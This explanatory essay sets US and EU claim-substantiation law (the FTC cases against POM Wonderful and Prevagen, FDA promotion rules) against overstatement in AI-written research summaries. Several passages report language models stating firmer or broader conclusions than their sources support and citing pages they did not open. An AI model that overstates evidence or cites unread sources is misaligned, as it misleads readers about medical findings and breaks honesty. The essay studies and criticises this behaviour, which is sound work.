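# Legal rules on substantiating claims as a model for AI that summarizes research

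## What claim substantiation rules do, and why they matter for AI summaries of research

Claim substantiation rules are laws and regulations that require a speaker, usually a seller, to have adequate evidence for a factual statement before making it. Regulators in the United States and the European Union apply them mostly to the promotion of medicines, foods and dietary supplements, because buyers can seldom tell for themselves whether these products work. Under these rules, a claim is any objective assertion that a text conveys to its readers, whether stated or implied. Substantiation is the evidence the speaker must have for the claim, weighed against the whole body of relevant research. An overstatement is a claim that is stronger, broader or more certain than that evidence allows.

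Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write large numbers of sentences of the same kind. In an AI research summary, a language model reports what one or more studies found, and many readers rely on the summary instead of reading the studies. Overstatement is common in these summaries too. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared reports from seven AI systems with the documents the reports cited, and found firmer conclusions than the documents supported in every system's output. Advertising regulators have spent decades working out how much evidence a given sentence needs, and AI developers now face the same question.

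### One trial, two sentences

In an invented example, researchers randomly assign 120 adults to take either Substance X or a placebo for 12 weeks. They announce in advance that they will judge X by its effect on systolic blood pressure, the upper figure in a reading, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Pressure falls slightly more with X than with placebo, but chance could easily produce the difference. After seeing the results, the researchers examine eight subgroups they had not planned to study separately. The difference is larger in one of them, people over 60.

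| Group | People | Extra fall in systolic pressure with X | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 120 | 2 mmHg | −1 to 5 | 0.19 |
| Over 60, one of eight subgroups examined | 44 | 6 mmHg | 1 to 11 | 0.02 |

A company advertises X as "clinically shown to lower blood pressure after 60." A reader asks a language model about the trial, and the model's summary says "X lowers blood pressure in older adults." Both claims are based on a real result and contain no made-up numbers, but they leave out that the trial found no clear effect overall, that the result comes from 44 people, and that the researchers also looked for an effect in seven other groups.

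### Reading the trial

The study of X is a randomized controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to X or a placebo, so the two groups should start out alike in age, diet, health and whatever else affects blood pressure. A later difference between the groups is evidence that X caused it. The trial includes a placebo group because blood pressure may fall over 12 weeks for reasons unrelated to the treatment. In an observational study, researchers do not assign treatments. They might find lower blood pressure among people who already take X than among people who do not, but people who buy X may also exercise more. *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, a manual for advertisers from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), states that such studies can show an association but do not prove a cause.

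The primary outcome is the measurement that researchers name beforehand as the test of the treatment. Here it is the change in systolic pressure across all 120 people. Naming it early keeps them from picking the most favorable number afterwards.

A 95% confidence interval is, loosely, the range of effects that fit the data. More exactly, if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. For the whole group the interval runs from −1 to 5, so the data fit a fall of 5 mmHg, no effect, or a slightly worse result than placebo. The p-value is another way to express this uncertainty. If X did nothing, a difference at least this large in either direction would turn up in 19% of such trials. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when that figure is below 5%.

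An effect is clinically significant if it is big enough to make a difference to a patient. A very large trial could establish a 2 mmHg fall in blood pressure beyond serious doubt, even though that is much smaller than the ordinary variation in one person's readings between doctor's visits. FTC staff expect advertisers' evidence to show both statistical and clinical significance.

The finding in people over 60 is a post hoc subgroup result, meaning that the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data. Its p-value of 0.02 would be significant for a single comparison, but the researchers made eight. If X had no effect on anyone and the eight comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. That lowers the threshold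 to 0.00625, and 0.02 is well above it. If the average benefit was 2 mmHg over everyone and 6 mmHg in the 44 oldest, it was roughly zero in the other 76 participants. X may still work only in people over 60, but researchers would need a new trial designed to test that.

A real dispute over Prevagen, a supplement that Quincy Bioscience sells and has promoted for memory, has followed almost the same course. The company ran a placebo-controlled trial of Prevagen. According to *FTC v. Quincy Bioscience Holding Co* (2019), an order from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, the FTC and New York State alleged that participants on Prevagen did not do significantly better than those on placebo in any of nine computerized tasks, that the company then ran more than 30 post hoc analyses, and that a few of these came out positive for small groups. If the product had no effect, 30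 comparisons would still produce one or two significant results by chance, on average.

### Evidence before speech

A ban on false statements works poorly in such cases. A regulator could show that the advertisement for X is false only by proving that X does not lower blood pressure after 60, and the trial does not prove that. The claim might be true, and settling it would take a larger study, which someone would have to pay for while the advertisement kept running.

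Under a substantiation rule, the question is whether a company had enough evidence for its exact words when it published them, rather than whether the product itself is good. The FTC's (1984) policy statement on advertising substantiation requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for every objective claim before they disseminate it. Favourable evidence found later may persuade the agency not to sue, but it does not excuse the firm for having made the claim without evidence.

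The FTC reasons that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it. Consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew the advertiser had none. A company that guesses correctly about its product therefore still misleads them about its evidence.

The Prevagen trial shows that a claim can lack adequate scientific support without being found materially misleading. Judge Louis Stanton's *Memorandum and Judgment* (2024), from the Southern District of New York, reports a jury's findings on eight advertising statements, including "Prevagen improves memory." The jury found that none of the eight was supported by competent and reliable scientific evidence, the FTC's standard for health claims. It found only two, both about memory problems associated with aging, materially misleading under New York law. Stanton ordered the company to stop using all eight. The company appealed,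 and a Second Circuit panel heard arguments on February 26, 2026, according to the law firm Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026). *Prevagen*, a timeline of the dispute from the campaign group Truth in Advertising, listed no ruling as of July 2026.

The approach is practical for AI because checking whether a chatbot had adequate grounds for a medical statement is easier than checking whether the statement is true, though still hard. Deciding whether every such statement is true would mean resolving thousands of open scientific questions. Sometimes a chatbot lacks adequate grounds because it hasn't opened its sources. Singha Roy and colleagues ran GPT Luna 5.6, an OpenAI model, with web search and found that it opened only 19% of the pages it cited. An advertiser who cited studies without reading them would struggle to show a reasonable basis for a claim, even if the studies turned out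 to support it.

### Three bodies of law

The FTC's rules are the broadest, since they cover advertising for nearly every kind of product, including food, supplements and nonprescription medicines. Congress created the agency in 1914 to stop unfair competition, and for a time courts required proof of harm to a competitor. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, recounts that the seller of an "anti-fat remedy" containing animal thyroid won its case in 1931 because of that requirement. Congress responded in 1938 with the Wheeler-Lea Amendment, which protected consumers directly. In the summer of 1971 the FTC began requiring major advertisers to submit support for their claims. In July 1972, in a case against the drug company Pfizer, it declared that making a claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law even if the claim is true.

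The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the promotion of prescription drugs in the United States. It has done so since the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which Congress passed after thalidomide, a sedative never approved in the United States, caused severe deformities in thousands of newborns abroad. According to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, the new law required manufacturers to show that a drug works, as well as that it is safe, before they could market it. It also transferred the regulation of prescription drug advertising from the FTC to the FDA. On June 20, 1963, the FDA announced regulations to carry out the amendments, including one set on promotion. By the time a prescription drug is advertised, the FDA has therefore already examined the evidence for it, which is not true of most products.

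European Union food law goes further and requires health claims to be approved before they are used. Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006, adopted in December 2006 and applied since July 2007, governs health claims on food labels and in food advertising, including those for supplements. It replaced differing national rules. The European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific agency for food, assesses the evidence. The European Commission and the member states then decide whether to authorize the claim, and national authorities enforce the rules in shops. Lawyers call this prior approval. The FTC has no equivalent for advertising and acts after a claim has been made.

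### How a language model writes a summary

Developers train a language model on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. They then adjust it further, often using ratings from people who compare its answers. To summarize the trial of X, the model takes in the request and the paper's text, calculates a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how readily it selects less likely tokens. After "X," both "lowered" and "lowers" may be likely, but "lowered" reports the result of one experiment, while "lowers" makes a general claim about the substance. This basic loop does not check the finished sentence against the numbers in the paper, although newer systems add steps in which the model searches for documents, rereads them and revises its draft.

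Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, catalogued small changes that broaden a finding. A summary may drop the quantities, turning a result in certain participants into a generic claim about a whole category of people. It may also change the past tense to the present, or turn a description into advice. For example, "X lowers blood pressure in older adults" is both generic and in the present tense. In one real case, researchers testing the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that two specified weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B, an older Meta model, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients. Its summary omitted the doses, the duration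 and the lack of effect on body mass index.

Some of the trouble may start with how models interpret generic sentences in papers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpret such sentences, and reports that the models may take them more broadly than their authors intended.

A model's errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning output that lacks support in the source or in fact, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. Overstatement is an awkward fit because part of the evidence does support the sentence, but Singha Roy and colleagues count it as a special case of hallucination. Measures designed for cruder errors can also miss it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) estimated hallucination from how closely a summary matched a reference text in wording and meaning, and changing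 "lowered" to "lowers" hardly affects a count of shared words.

### Faithfulness and substantiation

A summary is faithful if it agrees with the document it summarizes. Peters and Chin-Yee used faithfulness as their standard and deliberately did not ask whether the original papers' conclusions were justified. This is a sensible test for a user who wants to know what a paper contains, but it cannot catch an overstatement already in the paper.

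Medical researchers use the term "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results warrant. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 analysis that found spin in about 60% of sampled abstracts of trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant. The paper reproduces one abstract from a trial in 400 patients with advanced breast cancer. The time before the disease progressed did not differ significantly between the treatments (p = 0.43), yet the abstract ends by describing the results as slightly favouring treatment A. Earlier researchers had rewritten the abstract to remove the spin, and their version concludes that treatment A was not more effective. When Yun and colleagues had 22 models turn such pairs into plain-language summaries, the favourable slant carried over from the spun abstracts.

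Suppose the researchers who tested X end their abstract with "X lowers blood pressure in older adults." A model that repeats the sentence is faithful to the paper, but the claim has no more evidence behind it than before. If the abstract had instead reported no significant effect and called the subgroup result exploratory, the same output would also be unfaithful. If, in that case, several large trials elsewhere had established that X works in older people, the sentence would still misreport this paper but would be well substantiated.

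The difference affects what a system has to read. "In a 12-week trial of 120 adults, X did not significantly lower blood pressure" is a claim about one study, and a careful reading of that study is enough to support it. "X lowers blood pressure in older adults" is a claim about the substance. The FTC staff guidance requires an advertiser making such a claim to consider all the relevant well-conducted research, including trials that found no effect, and warns that an abstract is not enough to judge a study's quality. A model given a single paper can summarize it accurately, but cannot substantiate the broader claim from that paper alone.

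How much AI developers and regulators could take from these laws depends on whether the rules are definite enough for different testers to reach the same verdict on the same summary, and whether they provide a workable way to enforce that standard. An advertising regulator deals with a company that chose its words, showed them to the public and must produce its evidence on demand. A language model, however, writes a new sentence for each reader, and usually nobody has reviewed the evidence for that sentence before the reader sees it.

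## How the US Federal Trade Commission tests advertising claims

FTC staff test an advertisement in two steps. They first identify the claims it conveys, then ask whether the company had adequate evidence for each one before publishing it. A claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do, but the agency presumes that health claims are. Staff explain this test most fully in the *Health Products Compliance Guidance* of December 2022, which draws on more than 200 cases brought since 1998.

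### Finding the claims

A company needs evidence for both express claims, which its advertisement states, and implied claims, which readers reasonably take from it. In one of the guidance's invented examples, an advertisement states that 90% of cardiologists take a certain vitamin. Readers will probably conclude that the vitamin is good for the heart, so the company needs evidence for that medical claim as well as for the 90% figure.

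The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, which is what reasonable readers take from the whole text. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) said it would examine "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately." Accurate statements can add up to a deceptive advertisement. Suppose the maker of an infant formula advertises that an added ingredient relieves colic, and prints a chart from a pediatric journal in which colicky babies cry less over their first 12 weeks. The chart is correct, but it shows only that babies cry less as they get older. In the advertisement, it suggests that the formula is the reason.

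Whether a reading of an advertisement is reasonable depends on the audience. The FTC would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, while people with a terminal illness may be especially susceptible to a promised cure. If reasonable readers understand an advertisement differently, the company is liable for each reasonable reading that is false or unsupported, even one it didn't intend. It is not liable for foolish readings. The Commission observed in 1963 that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that it is not deceptive to sell pastry made in America as Danish pastry. An advertisement can be deceptive even if most readers understand it correctly. The usual threshold is that it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, and past decisions have accepted figures from 10% to 22%.

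The FTC does not always need a survey to establish what readers understood. Kraft advertised that five ounces of milk went into each of its cheese slices. The agency found that this implied a slice had as much calcium as the milk, although some of the calcium is lost in processing. Kraft argued that the FTC could not find an implied claim without survey evidence, but in 1992 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that commissioners may rely on their own reading when a claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement. In less clear cases they need outside evidence, such as a copy test, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they took it to mean.

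Even trained readers can disagree about what an advertisement implies. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, Judge Srinivasan (2015) of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts the FTC's case against a pomegranate juice seller over 43 advertisements and promotional items. The agency's administrative law judge found implied disease claims in 19 of them. Four of the five commissioners found such claims in 36, and the fifth would have found them in fewer. This disagreement was about what the ads claimed, which the FTC decides first, before weighing the evidence for a claim.

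### A reasonable basis

The second step goes back to the 1972 Pfizer case, which concerned a nonprescription treatment for minor burns and sunburn. The Commission decided that a single test had to be adequate and well controlled to provide a reasonable basis for claiming that the treatment worked.

Other claims may need more evidence or less. In its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) lists six factors that set the level:

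- the type of product
- the type of claim
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

Most of these factors favor requiring strong evidence for Substance X. It is a health product, and buyers cannot easily check whether it works, because blood pressure varies from day to day and may fall with a placebo. If the claim is false, someone over 60 might take X in place of a medicine that works. The benefits of a true claim and the cost of proving it can favor a lower standard, since a very expensive standard of proof could keep useful information from the public. But a blood pressure trial takes weeks, so its cost does little to justify weaker evidence here.

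The FTC may consider evidence that emerges after an advertisement has run when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether gaps in the company's earlier evidence matter in practice, and how broad an order should be. If a company advertised in March and a large trial confirmed its claim in October, it could not substitute that trial for the evidence it lacked in March. Later evidence counts towards the adequacy of the earlier evidence only if it sheds light on that evidence.

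### Claims about the evidence itself

"X lowers blood pressure" is an efficacy claim because it asserts only a benefit. "Clinically shown to lower blood pressure" is an establishment claim because it also describes the strength of the evidence. A company making an establishment claim must have at least the evidence its words describe. According to Srinivasan, if the advertisement names a specific kind of support, the company must have that support, and if the wording is general, as in "medically proven," it needs enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the relevant field.

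In one example from the FTC guidance, the claim "Scientists Now Agree!" is false unless the company can show that scientists have reached a consensus. In another, an advertiser cites "Nobel Prize-Winning" research and says that $5 million in government-funded research proved its product effective. The prize was for an unrelated use of the ingredient, and the government research covered only safety, so these statements are deceptive even if the company has other, sound evidence that the product works. A third company sells a sports drink with a "clinically tested ingredient" for endurance. Readers will assume that the tests came out well and that the drink itself provides the benefit, so evidence about the isolated ingredient may not be enough. An advertisement can also make an establishment claim without words, through pictures of white coats, microscopes and medical journals.

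Mentioning a study does not automatically create an establishment claim. POM complained that the FTC had adopted a rule that it does, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed. An advertiser may describe specific research in enough detail for consumers to judge its validity, but POM's advertisements presented the results as convincing proof.

### The evidence rules for health claims

Under the six factors, health claims need competent and reliable scientific evidence. The FTC defines this in its guidance as research that qualified experts have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The research must also be sufficient in quality and quantity to show that the claim is true when considered with all other relevant research. FTC staff generally expect randomized controlled trials in people. They set no minimum number, although a second trial by independent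 researchers adds weight.

Researchers should write down their question, methods and outcomes before they begin, and randomly assign people to a treatment or control group. Where feasible, neither the participants nor the researchers should know who is receiving the treatment (double blinding). The analysis should include everyone the researchers assigned, even people who dropped out. The difference between the groups must be both statistically and clinically significant. If the advertisement suggests a lasting benefit, the trial must run long enough to show one.

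One hypothetical trial in the guidance goes wrong in much the same way as the trial of X. The maker of a protein shake tests it against a placebo in 200 people with osteoarthritis over 90 days. The shake group improves significantly from its starting condition, but the placebo group also improves, and the difference between the groups is not significant. The company then searches the data and finds a significant benefit in a small subgroup with the mildest disease. FTC staff treat this finding as a reason to run a new trial in people with mild osteoarthritis, not as evidence for a claim.

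They take the same view of a company that measures depression in eight ways, finds a benefit on one measure and does not correct statistically for the number of measures. The risk of a chance finding is about the same as for the eight subgroups in the trial of X.

Observational studies can support a health claim only if experts in the field accept them as a substitute for trials and trials are not feasible. The guidance allows this for a supplement that may help preserve vision into old age. A trial would take at least ten years, two large observational studies show a strong association, and researchers have identified a plausible mechanism. But the company must not suggest that buyers will see better right away. Studies in animals or isolated cells provide only background unless human trials confirm them, and customer testimonials are never enough to support a health claim.

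Official health advice is not enough to substantiate an advertising claim about a specific product. A medical institution may sensibly recommend mental exercise based on the best available evidence, but its recommendation does not show that a particular brain-training program improves memory.

A company must also consider studies that contradict its claim. Suppose two controlled six-week trials find that a supplement reduces body fat slightly, and an equally good 12-week trial finds no significant effect. Although two of the three trials found an effect, FTC staff conclude that any effect is very small and may not last, so a claim of substantial fat loss is unsubstantiated. If a stronger body of evidence contradicts the claimed effect, even a carefully qualified claim is likely to be deceptive.

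Finally, the evidence has to fit the claim. In one case, the FTC charged that a company had advertised the benefits of 100 milligrams of the fatty acid DHA for children's brains and eyes, when its supplement contained 100 micrograms, a thousandth as much. The people studied matter too. Trials of a tea in patients with poor blood circulation to the brain do not show that it makes healthy adults mentally sharper. The outcome tested must also match the one advertised. The guidance gives the example of brain-training software that improved performance on three laboratory tests of working memory, the short-term handling of information such as numbers. The advertisement calls the software "clinically proven to improve memory" and shows a man looking for his keys, which depends on a different kind of memory that the researchers did not test.

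### POM Wonderful

From 2003 to 2010, POM advertised its juice and supplements as ways to treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. By then, the company and its owners had spent more than $35 million on pomegranate research and sponsored over 100 studies. Srinivasan describes six that mattered to the case.

| Study | Design | Result | What POM advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
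| Artery thickness, Aviram | 10 patients on juice, 9 without; no random assignment or placebo | Down by up to 30% with juice, up 9% without | "30% decrease in arterial plaque" |
| Artery thickness, Ornish | 73 patients, randomized, placebo, 1 year | No significant difference | Nothing |
| Artery thickness, Davidson | 289 patients, randomized, placebo, 18 months | No significant difference overall | Nothing |
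| Blood flow to the heart, Ornish | 45 patients, randomized, placebo, 3 months | Better on one of three measures | A 17% improvement |
| Prostate cancer, Pantuck | 46 patients after treatment, no control group | Tumor marker took 54 months to double, up from 15 | The same figures |
| Erectile dysfunction, Padma-Nathan | 53 men, four weeks on each drink | p = 0.058 on one questionnaire, p = 0.72 on another | The first result only |

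The studies of artery thickness show the problem most clearly. The smallest and weakest found a 30% reduction, which two larger randomized trials failed to confirm. POM knew the results of both trials by 2006 and at first delayed publication of one, the Davidson study. In 2008 and 2009 it still spent $1 million on newspaper and magazine advertisements that promoted the 30% figure. Davidson's team did see arteries thin by 4% to 9% in patients with high triglycerides and low "good" cholesterol, but they had not planned those comparisons and warned readers to treat them with caution.

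The other studies had different faults. Ornish planned the blood flow study for 12 months but ended it after three, later testifying that POM's owners had not provided the money. The placebo group had also started with worse blood flow, which may have skewed the comparison. The prostate study had no control group, and Pantuck pointed out that surgery or radiation alone could have slowed the rise in the tumor marker. Padma-Nathan used two questionnaires, one with 15 questions and a record of statistical reliability, and one with a single question that nobody had validated. On the single question, 47% of the men reported improvement with juice, against 32% with placebo. POM advertised this as a "50% greater likelihood" of improvement. The ratio is roughly right, but the difference just missed statistical significance, and the 15-question questionnaire showed almost no effect.

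POM objected that trials of this kind are impractical for food because a company cannot disguise a fruit or ethically deprive people of a nutrient for a decade. The court replied that POM itself had tested its juice against placebo drinks, and that withholding pomegranate juice is not unethical because nobody needs it. A company that cannot afford a trial can make a weaker claim and disclose the limits of its evidence. One of the FTC's experts, Meir Stampfer of Harvard, admitted to giving advice on diet and exercise without support from randomized trials. But he explained that advice based on the best available evidence does not establish a cause, whereas POM had advertised a causal effect.

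The court therefore upheld the finding of deception and the requirement that POM have a randomized trial behind any future claim to treat or prevent disease, but it rejected the FTC's demand for two trials. Srinivasan reasoned that although two trials are more reliable than one, three are more reliable than two, and the agency had not justified setting the minimum at two for every disease. Even if every expert in the field regarded one very large, perfectly conducted trial as conclusive, the FTC's order would have barred POM from telling consumers about it without a disclaimer, and they might have missed true information about preventing a serious illness. The court treated this restriction as a free speech problem. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the court left open the possibility that the FTC could justify a two-trial requirement in another case.

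### Prevagen

Prevagen's maker, Quincy Bioscience, had a proper randomized trial, which most of POM's advertising lacked. According to the FTC, the trial showed no significant benefit on any of its nine tasks, so the company relied on a few of more than 30 post hoc analyses. If Prevagen did nothing and 30 such analyses were independent, the chance of at least one positive result would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Analyses of the same people overlap, so the true figure would differ.

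The first judge to hear the case dismissed it in 2017. According to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that supported the appeal, the court held that the FTC and New York had shown only a greater risk that the memory claims were wrong, not that they were wrong. That reasoning suits a ban on false statements, but a claim fails a substantiation rule if there is a high risk that its supporting result arose by chance. The appeals court revived the case in 2019. Citeline's trade-press report *FTC's Prevagen Complaint Revived* noted that the ruling did not contain the rebuke of the FTC's evidence standard that the supplement industry had hoped for.

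In 2024, the jury found all eight statements unsupported but only two materially misleading. If every objective claim implies that the advertiser has evidence, as the FTC reasons, the other six should have been misleading too. The jury was applying New York law, but Judge Stanton considered its factual findings binding under the FTC Act too. *Prevagen*, the timeline from Truth in Advertising, records that Stanton found the company liable under that Act for claiming that its product reduces memory problems associated with aging.

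The injunction still covers all eight statements, because Stanton applied a second New York statute more broadly. The latest substantive ruling in the timeline, the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2024), affirmed the nationwide injunction in December 2024. According to CSPI's summary, Quincy may no longer advertise that Prevagen improves memory, works within 90 days or is "clinically proven."

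All three parties have appealed. According to Mintz, the arguments in February 2026 centered partly on whether a statement must be materially misleading to violate New York's broader statute. Mintz (2026) explained before the hearing that New York also wants the court to find that the other six statements violated its consumer protection laws, while Quincy objects to a state statute applying nationwide. The court may therefore decide whether lack of evidence is enough for a violation, at least under New York law.

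### A flexible standard or a fixed one

Lawyers for the supplement industry argue that the 2022 guidance replaced a flexible standard with a rigid one. *Misguided*, a critique by Kelley Drye, a law firm that represents supplement companies, notes that the 1998 version called human trials the "most reliable" evidence but did not generally require them. The 1998 version also accepted observational research when other evidence, such as a known biological mechanism, supported it. According to another legal commentary, on JD Supra, the guiding principle in 1998 was what experts in the field would generally consider adequate. In an interview for Citeline's *FTC’s Health Products Guidance*, Kelley Drye partner John Villafranco described a decade-long shift toward a "drug-like" standard. Villafranco also represents the makers of Prevagen, as Quincy Bioscience's *Page Proof Brief for Defendants-Appellants-Cross-Appellees*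 (2025) shows.

FTC staff say that courts have long required trials for health claims, citing cases on weight loss, hair removal and erectile dysfunction, among others. Industry lawyers instead cite a 2015 decision in favor of the drug company Bayer. In that case, a federal judge in New Jersey ruled that an earlier settlement with the FTC did not require trials. Staff regard the ruling as a narrow one about the wording of one settlement. According to the law firm Cooley (2023), they wanted the new guidance to dispel what they call "urban myths" about the evidence that health claims need.

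Kelley Drye and the FTC staff are each partly right. Kelley Drye goes too far in writing that only randomized trials will now suffice, since the vision supplement in the guidance passes without one. But the exception is narrower than before, because a company now has to show that a trial is not feasible. The POM decision does not fully support the staff's position either. In that case, the Commission required trials for claims about treating or preventing disease and deliberately left open what more general health claims need. The guidance covers those claims too, but it is staff advice and does not have the force of law. The difference matters most for modest claims about ordinary nutrients, whose effects may take decades to appear.

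### The verdict on Substance X

Suppose a company advertises a dietary supplement as "clinically shown to lower blood pressure after 60." The advertisement expressly claims that the supplement works in people over 60 and that clinical research has established this. Readers will probably also assume that the effect is big enough to matter. If the advertisement mentions hypertension or shows a patient with a doctor, it may imply that the supplement treats a disease.

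The claim fails because the trial's primary outcome was not significant and the result in people over 60 is an uncorrected post hoc finding. A fall of 6 mmHg could well matter to a patient, but the figure is not reliable. Removing "clinically shown" would turn the slogan into a plain efficacy claim, but the company would still need competent and reliable scientific evidence for it, which this trial does not provide. The dispute over the 2022 guidance makes no difference, because a trial of X is plainly feasible and the company has already run one.

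The language model's sentence, "X lowers blood pressure in older adults," would fail as advertising copy for the same reasons. It does not mention proof, but the model wrote it in answer to a question about a trial. A reasonable reader would think the trial had established it, so its net impression includes an establishment claim.

Another invented example in the guidance describes roughly the evidence that the makers of X would need. A company tests a supplement for joint flexibility in 100 people over 65 for 12 weeks, a slightly smaller trial than the one for X. The researchers planned from the start to study older people, and they find a dramatic and statistically significant benefit over placebo. Several large independent trials of a similar formulation and dose agree, and an outside expert reviews all the evidence before the company advertises. FTC staff conclude that the claim is probably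 substantiated.

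## How US drug promotion law defines a misleading claim

When the FTC investigates an advertisement for a supplement, its staff must assess the evidence from the beginning. For prescription drugs, the FDA does most of that assessment once, before the drug goes on sale. Its reviewers examine the trials and approve a document that describes the drug's effects, dose and risks, and who should take it. This document can run to dozens of pages. Its official name is the prescribing information, but most people call it the label. When the company later promotes the drug, FDA staff compare its claims with the label.

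### The label as a reference document

The FDA approves a drug only if there is substantial evidence that it works. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the official collection of US agency rules, defines this evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations by experts qualified to evaluate the drug. The investigations must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug is safe and effective for its stated uses. A well-controlled investigation includes a valid comparison, usually with a placebo or another treatment. The FDA has traditionally expected two such trials, although a 1997 law allows it to accept one trial with other confirming evidence.

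Each approval covers particular uses, called indications, such as lowering blood pressure in adults with hypertension. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not advertise it for those uses, because section 202.1 of the regulations, which governs prescription drug advertising, forbids suggesting any use outside the approved label (paragraph (e)(4)(i)(a)).

A company that breaks these rules has misbranded its drug. The term originally described false labels, but it now covers misleading advertising as well. Under *Prescription Drug Advertising* in the Code of Federal Regulations, an unlawful advertisement misbrands both the stock the company holds and any stock still on its way to buyers. Distributing that stock is then illegal, even if the medicine is sound and the violation is a single sentence in a commercial. Leaving something out can also misbrand a drug. In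 its warning letter *ImmunityBio, Inc* (2026), FDA explained that it considers both what a promotion suggests and which material facts it fails to reveal.

The FDA approves a drug's label in advance but usually not its advertisements. Companies must send the agency a copy of each promotional piece when they first use it, and they may ask for comments earlier. The FDA can require advance approval of a drug's advertisements only in rare cases, such as when a company has failed to publicize newly discovered deaths or serious injuries.

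The label gives everyone who checks an advertisement the same starting point, which the FTC's system lacks. But someone must first review the evidence and write down the result. No agency has prepared a label for coffee, exercise or most other research topics people ask chatbots about. A label can also become outdated, since the FDA and the company have to revise it as new trials appear.

### Fair balance between benefits and risks

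An advertisement must cover a drug's side effects and contraindications (the conditions in which people should not take it) in about as much depth and detail as its benefits. This requirement, in paragraph (e)(5)(ii) of the regulation, is called fair balance. Despite its name, it does not concern the balance of scientific opinion or of positive and negative trials. A company could have excellent evidence for every benefit it mentions and still break the rule by leaving out the risks.

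A correct statement in one part of an advertisement does not correct a misleading one in another (paragraph (e)(3)(i)). An advertisement may also be misleading if its risk information is much harder to read than its claims of benefit (paragraph (e)(7)(viii)). Television commercials must present the major risks in plain language, in speech and on-screen text at the same time, without distracting sounds or pictures. The law firm Covington & Burling reports that in December 2025, FDA staff objected to a commercial for Nexlizet, a cholesterol drug, in which cartoon "lipid lurkers" swam and flipped through an artery during the risk information.

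### The list of misleading claims

Paragraphs (e)(6) and (e)(7) list 33 ways in which a drug advertisement can mislead. The 20 in (e)(6) make it misleading outright, unless the company obtains a waiver by showing that its particular advertisement does not mislead. The 13 in (e)(7) may make it misleading, depending on the circumstances. Some concern page layout or how an advertisement presents side effects, but most of the rest describe errors in reporting research.

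| Type of error | What the advertisement does | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Suggests that the drug works better, or in more conditions or patients, than substantial evidence has shown | (e)(6)(i) |
| Too broad | Implies that a study reflects larger or more general experience than it does | (e)(6)(v) |
| Too broad | Uses a study of healthy people without saying so | (e)(6)(xiii) |
| Wrong dose | Uses favorable data from patients who took a dose not on the label | (e)(6)(xvii) |
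| Wrong cause | Omits that another treatment or a placebo effect may explain the result | (e)(6)(vi) |
| Laboratory evidence | Suggests that animal or test-tube results matter for patients when nobody has shown this | (e)(6)(vii) |
| Comparison | Suggests that the drug is better than another without substantial evidence | (e)(6)(ii) |
| Comparison | Wrongly treats "no significant difference" as proof that two treatments are equivalent | (e)(6)(xv) |
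| Statistics | Pools small or dissimilar studies so that they look like strong evidence | (e)(6)(xiv) |
| Statistics | Relies on statistical significance without showing clinical significance, or hides the variation around an average | (e)(7)(ii) |
| Statistics | Searches data after the fact for findings that the study does not soundly support | (e)(7)(iii) |
| Selective sources | Relies on favorable findings that newer and more credible evidence has overturned | (e)(6)(iii) |
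| Selective sources | Quotes an authority's praise but not the same authority's later doubts | (e)(6)(viii) |
| Selective sources | Quotes out of context, or cites a source that does not support the claim | (e)(6)(ix), (x) |
| Omitted risks | Picks out reports with few side effects to make the drug look safer | (e)(6)(iv) |

The rule on "no significant difference" covers an easy mistake to make when summarizing a trial. Suppose an established drug lowers blood pressure by 2 mmHg more than Substance X in a trial, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 5. The difference is not significant, but the treatments may not be equivalent, because the data are also compatible with X lowering blood pressure by 5 mmHg less. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then find that the whole interval falls within that limit.

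Paragraph (e)(7)(ii) covers the reverse problem, a difference that is real but too small to matter. An advertisement could not use even a very small p-value for such a difference to suggest that patients would be better off.

The errors that Peters and Chin-Yee found in AI summaries most resemble overbroad claims. For example, LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary of the dulaglutide trial presented a limited result as general experience with the drug. If a summary like this appeared in an advertisement, FDA reviewers could challenge it under (e)(6)(v). They would also check the label, which might support the broader statement with evidence from other trials.

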